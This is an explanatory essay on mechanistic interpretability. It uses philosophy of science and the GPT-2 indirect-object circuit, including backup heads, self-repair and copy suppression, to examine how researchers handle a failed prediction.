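# How interpretability researchers respond when a mechanistic account makes a wrong prediction

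## What a mechanistic account is and what it predicts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the parts and steps inside it. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the method it uses for any particular task and usually do not know what that method is. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and tries to work out which internal parts produce it and how. The resulting explanation is called a mechanistic account.

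A mechanistic account makes predictions that other people can check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a wrong prediction counts against an account, and published accounts have often made wrong predictions. Understanding how they went wrong requires some knowledge of the networks and of a few experimental techniques.

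### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most of this research concerns transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then gives a score to every possible next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens.

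The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, but not for later ones. It then takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. The MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a large set of simple units called neurons. Roughly speaking, MLP layers transform information and often supply stored facts. Given "The Colosseum is in", for instance, an MLP layer might add information about Rome at the position of "Colosseum", and a later head might carry it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

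Every component reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The last step multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

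The running sum makes transformers comparatively easy to take apart. Because the last step is linear, researchers can write each logit as a sum of contributions, one per component (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). If a head adds 1.2 to the logit for "Rome" and 0.2 to the logit for "Paris", it favours "Rome" by 1.0. The model also rescales the vector along the way, but for any one input researchers can treat the rescaling as a constant. These contributions don't include a head's indirect effect, which comes from changing what every later component reads. Researchers have to intervene on the model to measure that effect.

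### Removing and replacing parts

Experiments of this kind usually measure how well the model is doing by the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one. If the right answer, "Rome", gets 15 and "Paris" gets 11, the logit difference is 4. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to the other common measures. It doesn't change when a component raises all city names equally, and it changes roughly in proportion to changes in the running sum. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that only lowers the wrong answer's logit will raise it and can look like an improvement.

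To ablate a component, researchers replace its output and measure what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt. The choice can change the result. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may never receive it in normal operation, so a drop in performance after zero ablation can come from general disruption and be weak evidence about what the component does.

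In activation patching, the researcher chooses the replacement value more deliberately. She takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". She runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values. Then she runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's output with its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the information about the landmark is.

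Copying a value from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, which amounts to resample ablation, shows whether the behaviour depends on the original value. Copying from clean to corrupted shows whether the value is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logical example to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer when either A or B sends it the right signal. Corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still works, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that A plays no part. Now suppose C needs both signals. Corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not bring it back.

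Patching also finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that deal with the person but misses any that make the answer a country, since both answers are countries. The result holds for the kind of prompt the researcher tried and may not hold for others.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal values, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, without intervening on the network. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues advise treating probes only as a source of hypotheses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline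 Harding. Before calling a pattern of internal values a representation of something, they also want evidence that removing the information hurts the network's performance and that inserting it where it does not belong produces the corresponding mistake.

### Circuits and the faithfulness score

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed the best-known one, a set of 26 attention heads, to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies indirect objects.

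Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. For example, if the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 on some set of prompts and the circuit alone averages 3.5, faithfulness is 3.5 / 4.0, or 87.5%. Some researchers first subtract from both averages the score of an empty circuit, in which they have ablated every component. If the empty circuit scored 2.0, faithfulness would be (3.5 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0), or 75%.

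Either figure is an average, which can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose the full model scored 5 on nine prompts and −5 on a tenth, where it gave the wrong answer, for an average of 4.0. If the circuit scored 3.5 on all ten, its faithfulness would be 87.5%, but it would not reproduce the model's only mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the real indirect-object circuit. The circuit scored 95.6% and matched the model's choice on more than 97% of the prompts that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

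The same circuit's score fell to 64.4% when Zhang and colleagues switched from mean to resample ablation. Faithfulness therefore depends on how the rest of the model is ablated as well as on the circuit, and a percentage reported without that method is hard to interpret. Scores can also exceed 100%, because some heads push against the right answer and a circuit that omits them does better than the full model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size and found that the score can be higher for the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

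A more fundamental problem, which a better average would not fix, is that a circuit can score well even when its discoverers' explanation of it is wrong. In the invented case, we can't learn anything from the 87.5% about what any head in the circuit does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too.

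### Four kinds of prediction

Researchers test a mechanistic account by drawing predictions from it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" from its position to the position of "Peace", which comes next. A single neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the logit for "Prize". No other component affects the completion. An account this specific supports four kinds of prediction.

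| What the researcher does | What the Nobel account predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Removes a part | With the neuron's output set to zero, "Nobel Peace" no longer leads to "Prize". |
| Replaces a part's value | With the neuron's value from "Nobel Peace" copied into a run on two random words, the model answers "Prize". |
| Tries a new kind of input | With a word between "Nobel" and "Peace", the neuron stays quiet, because the head copies only from the position just before. |
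| Edits the network | With the neuron's outgoing weights changed to favour "Medal", the model writes "Nobel Peace Medal" and is otherwise unchanged. |

Predictions about removal and replacement are usually the easiest to test. They are also the least surprising when they succeed, since researchers tend to find circuits by removing and replacing parts. Predictions about new inputs and edits test an account outside the conditions in which its proposers built it. One demanding edit is to rebuild a part by hand. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained how an image network detects curves, then replaced some of its parts with simple handmade ones.

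Each of the four predictions depends on assumptions beyond the account. The prediction about removal assumes that no other component takes over when the neuron is silenced, and the one about editing assumes that the neuron does nothing else. Philosophers of science call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, a researcher can attribute the failure to one of them instead of to the account.

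### Wrong, vague, and where versus how

A prediction can be wrong only if it is definite. Suppose that ablating a certain head in the earlier model reduces the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.8. A researcher who predicted that it would fall below 2.0 was wrong. A researcher who wrote that the head "contributes to" the behaviour can count the same result as support, and could have done so for almost any result. The vaguer claim avoids being wrong, but it tells us less.

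Much of the field's language is closer to the second researcher's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, objects to labels such as the claim that a feature "fires on noun-adjective sequences", because a sceptical reader cannot tell from such a label whether its author found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It proposes fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passes. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues ask for a stable internal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. They judge that many current accounts fall short, because an intervention on one unit often disturbs several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

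Accounts also differ in whether they identify where in the network a behaviour arises or explain how the parts there produce it. Automated methods have become good at locating the parts. Explaining what those parts do is still slow and hard to standardise, according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*. They gave the task to AI agents and got useful explanations, but reliable validation was the main obstacle.

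Knowing how a model does something supports more predictions than knowing only where it happens. Someone who knows only that the Nobel neuron matters can expect removing it to disrupt the model's output, but has no grounds for predicting what an extra word will do or which edit would yield "Medal". Those predictions come from the description of how the head and the neuron work. Researchers can easily mistake good evidence about location for evidence about method.

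When a definite prediction fails, a researcher can repair the account, claim less for it, find fault with the test, or give the account up. Which of these do researchers choose, and does the choice make their next account more reliable?

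## When saving a theory from a failed prediction is legitimate

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what scientists should do when a prediction fails. Most of their examples come from physics and astronomy, but the same problem arises when a researcher ablates an attention head, expecting a large effect, and the model's behavior barely changes. Either keeping or abandoning her account may be a mistake. No philosopher has produced a rule that settles every case, but their proposals overlap enough to give some guidance.

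### A test involves more than the theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction, she also needs assumptions about her instruments, the conditions of the experiment and much else. If the prediction fails, at least one member of this group is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, *How to never be wrong*, 2018). In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. People often combine the two claims under the name "Duhem-Quine thesis". Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, considers the name something of a misnomer because the claims differ in important ways. Duhem's narrower claim is enough to create a problem for interpretability.

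The researcher in the previous section predicted that ablating a head would push the logit difference below 2.0, but it fell only from 4.0 to 3.8. Suppose her account was that this head carries the city from "Colosseum" to the last position, where the model answers "Rome". Her prediction depended on at least five assumptions, and an error in any of them could explain the small drop.

| Part of the bundle | What might be wrong with it |
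| --- | --- |
| The account | The head does some other job. |
| The ablation method | She used the head's average output, and most of her prompts were about Rome, so the average still contained the answer. |
| The metric | The ablation lowered the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" equally, which leaves their difference unchanged. |
| The prompts | Many of them mentioned Italy, so the model could find the city another way. |
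| The choice of components | A second head carries the same information, and she left it alone. |

The researcher needs some reason beyond logic to choose a row of the table. She makes no logical mistake if she blames the ablation method and keeps her account, or if she trusts the method and rejects her account.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century, both times with Newton's theory of gravitation. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, they noticed that the planet did not move quite as the theory predicted. By 1845 Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England had independently worked out that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities. In 1846 astronomers observed Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted.

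Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury. The point at which its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Le Verrier attributed the excess to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity later gave the right figure for Mercury without an extra planet, as Gershman recounts.

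The two rescues had the same author and the same form, and both protected a theory with an outstanding record, so nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which was correct. Both could also be tested further, because a planet massive enough to disturb an orbit ought to be visible somewhere. Proposing Vulcan was therefore a legitimate rescue, even though the planet turned out not to exist. Holding on to the proposal became less reasonable as searches failed and, eventually, a better explanation arrived.

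Gershman calls Neptune an ad hoc hypothesis, meaning one designed to absorb an awkward result. Many philosophers use the term more narrowly, for a change that removes an anomaly without yielding a new testable prediction. Neither planet was ad hoc in that narrower sense, which is more useful for judging repairs.

### What a repair has to add

The narrower sense owes most to Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, a requirement that some definitions of interpretability now extend to mechanistic explanations. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, accepted that a theory's admirers can always rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting what it says, but held that this destroys or at least lowers its scientific status. In 1919 Popper described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings.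 Adler easily explained the case, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that a theory that can explain any case gains no support from the cases it explains. Einstein's theory, by contrast, would have failed if astronomers observing that year's eclipse had found that starlight did not bend near the Sun. Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

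Popper proposed a rule for repairing theories in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A scientist may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more. His example of a bad repair was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving objects shrink. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, and the proposed shrinkage was just enough to hide the effect. Popper complained that this merely restored agreement with the experiment.

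After criticism from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, Popper conceded that he had misjudged the standard example of his own rule, because the shrinking hypothesis did have testable consequences, though fewer than relativity. It is therefore safer to ask how much testable content a repair adds than to sort repairs into ad hoc and respectable. Popper also let scientists attribute a single unrepeatable reading to error, and he held that stray contrary observations do not refute a theory until someone describes an effect that others can reproduce.

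In the Colosseum case, the researcher might say that some other part of the model must have compensated for the ablated head. That saves her account but gives her no new prediction to test. If she instead names a particular head in the next layer, she commits herself to predicting that ablating both heads will bring the logit difference below 2.0.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's rule was too strict for any single repair, and judged whole sequences of repairs instead. He held that scientists working on a research programme share a hard core of claims they agree to keep, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments keep yielding new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only ever account for results that are already known. Lakatos also thought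 scientists are justified in rejecting a theory only when they have a better one. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, summarise this as the condition that the replacement must have more empirical content and agree with the evidence.

The criterion is easier to meet than it looks. The philosopher Deborah Mayo notes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996) that Lakatos conceded scientists could defend any hard core progressively. With enough ingenuity and some luck with the side predictions, they can defend a false core for a long time.

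Lakatos also described a way to escape an anomaly without changing the theory, which he called monster-barring. Leonhard Euler had observed that in a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A monster-barrer replies that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron and adjusts the definition to exclude it. Lakatos distinguished this from openly restricting the claim, for example to convex polyhedra, for which it is true.

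After a circuit fails on certain prompts, an interpretability researcher might decide that those prompts were never proper examples of the task. Popper's rules allow scientists to change a definition, but they must then treat the result as a new system and examine it afresh, and they may not secretly change how a word is used. A researcher who writes "the circuit explains the behaviour on prompts of this form only" has openly narrowed her claim. If she redefines the task without saying so, her readers will go on believing the original claim.

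### Earning a defence

Neither Popper nor Lakatos says much about which theories are worth saving. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that scientists should amend a theory or adjust its auxiliaries only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive track record, and shows no clear symptoms of degeneration. A theory builds that record by correctly predicting things that would have been improbable without it. Meehl offered the principle as friendly advice and did not try to rank the possible repairs, since nobody had found clear-cut rules for choosing among them.

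By this standard, the record of successful predictions from Newtonian mechanics justified the searches for both Neptune and Vulcan. Most mechanistic accounts have a much shorter record. If a circuit was published a year ago and has a good faithfulness score only on the prompts used to find it, researchers have little reason to defend it after a failed prediction. They have more reason if it correctly predicted the model's mistakes on a new kind of prompt.

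### The same argument in probabilities

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, provides a numerical check on Meehl's advice. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to another puzzle about Newton's theory, the gradual speeding up of the Moon's motion. When Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that the theory accounted for this, scientists hailed a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer fitted, but scientists treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling wanted to show that it was rational to count the apparent success strongly for the theory and the failure only slightly against it.

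Suppose a researcher gives her account a probability of 0.9 and gives 0.6 to an auxiliary hypothesis, such as that her ablation removes the information. She treats the two as independent, so she can multiply their probabilities. She then observes an anomaly that would be impossible if both were true. The anomaly has a probability of 0.05 if only the auxiliary is true, and 0.5 if the auxiliary is false, whether or not the account is true.

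| Account | Auxiliary | Prior probability | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |

The products add up to 0.203. To find the new probability of the account, she adds the products in the rows where it is true and divides by this total, which gives 0.180 / 0.203, or about 0.89. The same calculation for the auxiliary gives 0.003 / 0.203, or about 0.015. The account is almost as probable as it was before the failed prediction, and the auxiliary is very probably false.

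Now suppose she starts less confident in the account, at 0.5, and that the anomaly has a probability of 0.5 whenever at least one hypothesis is false. The products become 0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.35. Her confidence in the account falls to 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29, and her confidence in the auxiliary falls to 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43, so this time the account loses more than the auxiliary.

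Two things changed between the calculations, and they have different effects. The number that rose from 0.05 to 0.5 describes the rivals. If the account is false, some other account is true, and this number measures how strongly the alternatives, taken together, lead her to expect the anomaly when the ablation works properly. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds, the probability that the account is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by

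probability of the anomaly if the account is true / probability of the anomaly if the account is false

This ratio is 0.20 / 0.23, or 0.87, in the first calculation and 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, in the second. Neither fraction includes the account's starting probability. If she had started at 0.5 with the weak rivals, the account would have fallen only to 0.47. If she had started at 0.9 with the strong rivals, it would have fallen to 0.78. Her initial confidence in the account matters more for the auxiliary. With the strong rivals, the auxiliary ends at 0.13 if she starts at 0.9 and at 0.43 if she starts at 0.5.

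Dorling reached the same conclusion with somewhat different figures. Even with the starting probabilities reversed, 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory fell only to 0.56 while the auxiliary fell to 0.067. This was because almost all serious rivals to Newton's theory had as much trouble accounting for the Moon's motion. Dorling thought the opposite was usually true in the social sciences. When workers' living standards rose under capitalism, contrary to Marx's prediction, nearly every rival theory had led people to expect it, so Marx's defenders could not reasonably blame an auxiliary.

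In this respect, interpretability is probably closer to the social sciences than to physics. If ablating a head changes little, anyone can suggest that the head does something else or that the information travels by several routes, and both suggestions predict the result. Interpretability researchers are seldom in the position that let physicists defend Newton so confidently.

### Finding the part at fault

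Mayo accepts Dorling's arithmetic but denies that it solves Duhem's problem. Swapping all the numbers between the theory and the auxiliary reverses the verdict, so the calculation can describe how scientists assigned blame without showing that they assigned it correctly. In the first calculation above, the auxiliary's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.015 although nobody had examined it. Mayo would say that if the researcher has only modest evidence for the auxiliary, she can't conclude that her account is wrong. This is much weaker than concluding that the auxiliary is false, and the researcher may have to leave the question open until she knows more.

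A researcher who wants data to support her hypothesis needs what Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls a severe test. The hypothesis must fit the data, and it must have been very likely to fit less well if it were false. Suppose she picks the twenty heads with the largest effect on a set of prompts, then reports that a circuit made of those heads scores 90% on the same prompts. The circuit would probably have scored well even if her description of the heads were wrong, so the score is poor evidence for that description.

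The assumption blamed for a failed prediction should also be one that a sceptic can check without accepting the theory. During the 1919 eclipse, one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and Arthur Eddington attributed the discrepancy to a distorted mirror. Eddington was known to believe in Einstein's theory, which made its opponents more suspicious. His explanation carried weight because a detailed analysis of the data implicated the mirror, and a sceptic could check that analysis without taking any view of relativity. Rowbottom, in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), likewise argues that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses in their own right and use the results to decide what to do next.

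A researcher who blames her ablation method could similarly check whether a probe still finds the city in the model's internal values after the ablation, or try the method on a small network whose mechanism she built by hand. Such separate evidence can also count against her account. If she had already tested the auxiliary well enough to give it a probability of 0.95 in the second calculation, the account's probability would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05.

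Mayo cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's observation that auxiliary hypotheses often concern instruments, which scientists usually understand much better than the thing they are studying. This is less true in interpretability, because ablation and patching are about as new as the accounts researchers use them to test. Changing the ablation method can also change the score a lot, as it did for the indirect-object circuit. It is therefore often plausible that the instrument caused a failed prediction, which makes it more important to check whether it did.

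When the instrument is sound, the fault lies in the account, but perhaps in only one part of it. Lindley Darden, a philosopher of biology, compares finding that part to diagnosing a faulty machine. The scientist lays out the steps of the supposed mechanism, asks which step's failure could produce the anomaly, and changes that step first. In early genetics, which Darden studied closely, Mendel's theory predicted that crossing certain yellow mice would give three yellow offspring for every one of another colour, but breeders got closer to two. The fault might have been in how the parents formed eggs and sperm, in fertilisation, or in the survival of the embryos. If embryos that inherited the yellow factor from both parents died, litters should be smaller and some mothers should be carrying dead embryos. Biologists found both, and kept the rest of Mendel's theory.

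This approach should suit circuits, since researchers can intervene on each part separately. But the account has to describe distinct steps. If researchers claim only that a set of heads "implements" the behaviour, a failed prediction doesn't help them locate the error.

### Room for exploration

Requiring every repair to make a new prediction might stop a young field from developing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wrote in 1975 that "No theory ever agrees with all the facts in its domain". If scientists dropped ideas at the first anomaly, or refused all makeshift repairs, they would lose good ideas before anyone had the tools to develop them. Even Popper granted that untestable speculations can anticipate later science in important ways and may become testable.

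One of Lakatos's examples supports the objection. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atoms of every element weigh a whole number of times as much as hydrogen atoms. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5 times that of hydrogen. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but better purification did not help, and for decades their explanation looked unconvincing. About a century later, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so the samples had been impure in a way that no chemist of Prout's time could have detected.

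This is a good argument for letting people keep working on an account after a failed prediction, but not for believing the account in the meantime. A chemist who had relied on Prout's whole numbers to weigh out chlorine would have got the wrong amount. Researchers doing exploratory work can reasonably patch an account and continue, provided they say that the patch is untested.

### Four questions for each case

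These arguments suggest four questions to ask whenever researchers respond to a failed prediction. No single answer decides the matter.

1. Did anyone test the blamed assumption separately? Telescopes supplied such a test for Neptune. A researcher who blames her ablation method because her account would otherwise be wrong has not supplied one.

2. Did the revised account predict something new? The prediction has to concern a result that played no part in the revision, and it carries most weight if it could easily have failed. Whether it came true is a further matter, as Vulcan showed.

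3. Did the scope shrink? An account of how a model handles a whole task may become an account of how it handles one sentence pattern. That can be an honest and useful outcome, but the smaller claim should not go on enjoying the reputation of the larger one.

4. Did a rival do better? The rival must be a serious one. Mayo discusses the case of someone who sees a white swan and compares two hypotheses, that all swans are black and that 90% of them are white. The swan refutes the first and fits the second, but it has barely tested the figure of 90%. A circuit that outperforms a random selection of heads has beaten a competitor about as weak as the black swans.

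## Indirect objects: removing the key heads changed little

The indirect-object circuit is an account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, meaning the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 of them, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

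A person could answer by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. One of their experiments gave a result that the account did not predict, and four years later researchers were still arguing about the reason.

### How the circuit finds the answer

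The process starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads at the second "John" get the same information indirectly. They attend to the word "went", where a previous-token head has already stored the fact that "John" came just before it.

The rest happens at the last word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") collect the information from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output.

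| Class of head | Number | What the heads do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2 | Store at each word what the word before it was |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
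| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names after the name movers are gone |

This account covers how the model answers as well as where, and some of the evidence for it was strong. Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with values from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

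### The knockout that did little damage

Since every class contained several similar heads, Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any name movers, so they ablated all three known ones at once. If those heads write the answer, the logit difference should collapse without them, but it fell by only 5%.

They had already ruled out one easy explanation, that the averages used for the ablation still contained the answer. The averages came from sentences with three unrelated names, so they contained no information about which name to avoid, or even that there was one to avoid.

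Wang and colleagues next checked the assumption that no other head would take over. They used path patching, a technique they had introduced, which changes one head's output but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, while the other heads keep their normal values. When the destination is the model's output, path patching measures the head's direct effect on the answer. They measured direct effects again after the knockout and found that several heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors.

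They added eight of these to the circuit and called them backup name movers. They say they chose the eight "arbitrarily" from heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. Only four behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John". The circuit's boundary was somewhat loose, since an abstract Wang and colleagues published the same year put the total at 28 heads.

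They hypothesized that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. A model trained that way might well keep spare heads. They said that more work was needed, including on whether the effect occurs in other settings. The hypothesis was easy to test, because many models are trained without dropout.

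One reader commented on the team's forum post that the paper was compelling because the team would find a hypothesis "flawed in a subtle way, but then patch things to be better", and gave the backup heads as an example. Whether this patch was an improvement depends on what else the patched account got right.

### Testing for missing parts

Faithfulness alone could not show whether adding the backup and negative heads had improved the account. The full circuit of 26 heads had an average logit difference 0.46 below the model's, which is a faithfulness of 87%. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit that lacked those heads and came within 0.1 of the model, so by this measure the additions had made the account slightly worse.

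They therefore proposed a second test, completeness, and explained it with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 and a researcher has found only the first circuit. That circuit also scores 4.0 on its own, so its faithfulness is perfect. But if she removes it from both the model and her account, the model still scores 4.0 because the second circuit is intact, while her account is empty and scores 0. She can tell from this difference that her account was incomplete.

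In general, a complete circuit should keep matching the model whichever of the circuit's parts a researcher removes from both. For a set of parts K, the incompleteness score is

incompleteness = | score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K |

and it should be small for every possible K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes such as all the name movers, and finally sets that a greedy search built up one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

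The circuit passed the random and by-class tests with only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) The sets that produced these large gaps usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports these results and states in its introduction that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

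The simpler circuit failed the random and by-class tests, so the repair improved the account. Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because one of the by-class tests removes the name movers, and the team had added the backup heads to the circuit after seeing what happened when they removed the name movers. The random sets were a more independent check. On the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

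A third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. In the imaginary model, removing part of the first circuit has no effect while the second still works, so the researcher has to remove the second one first. A head therefore passes if removing it has an effect once some set of other heads is gone. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The backup heads had the smallest effects.

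Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later ran a stricter check called causal scrubbing. For every path outside the proposed circuit, it replaced the sentence with another from the same template that had different names. It let the MLP layers, which the team had not studied, run normally. The logit difference fell by about half, with wide variation between sentences, so paths that the account leaves out contribute a good deal to it.

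### The dropout guess fails

Within a year, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported the same compensation in a model that did not have the supposed cause. The researchers studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as GPT-2 small, as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the damage from ablating that layer. Ablation should do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests, because it also removes information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more.

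Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout. Dropout might still encourage compensation in GPT-2 small, but a model can evidently develop it without dropout, so dropout is not a general explanation. The phenomenon was now called self-repair, and its cause was still unknown.

### Heads that stop objecting

Part of the explanation came from the negative name movers, which had been in the circuit from the beginning. The stronger of the two is head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what it does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love", and head 10.7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. When they deleted everything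 the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

In the indirect-object sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers the score for "Mary". With the name movers ablated, there is much less of a prediction to suppress, and the head lowers the score less. The score therefore partly recovers even though no backup head has become active. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the ablation, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

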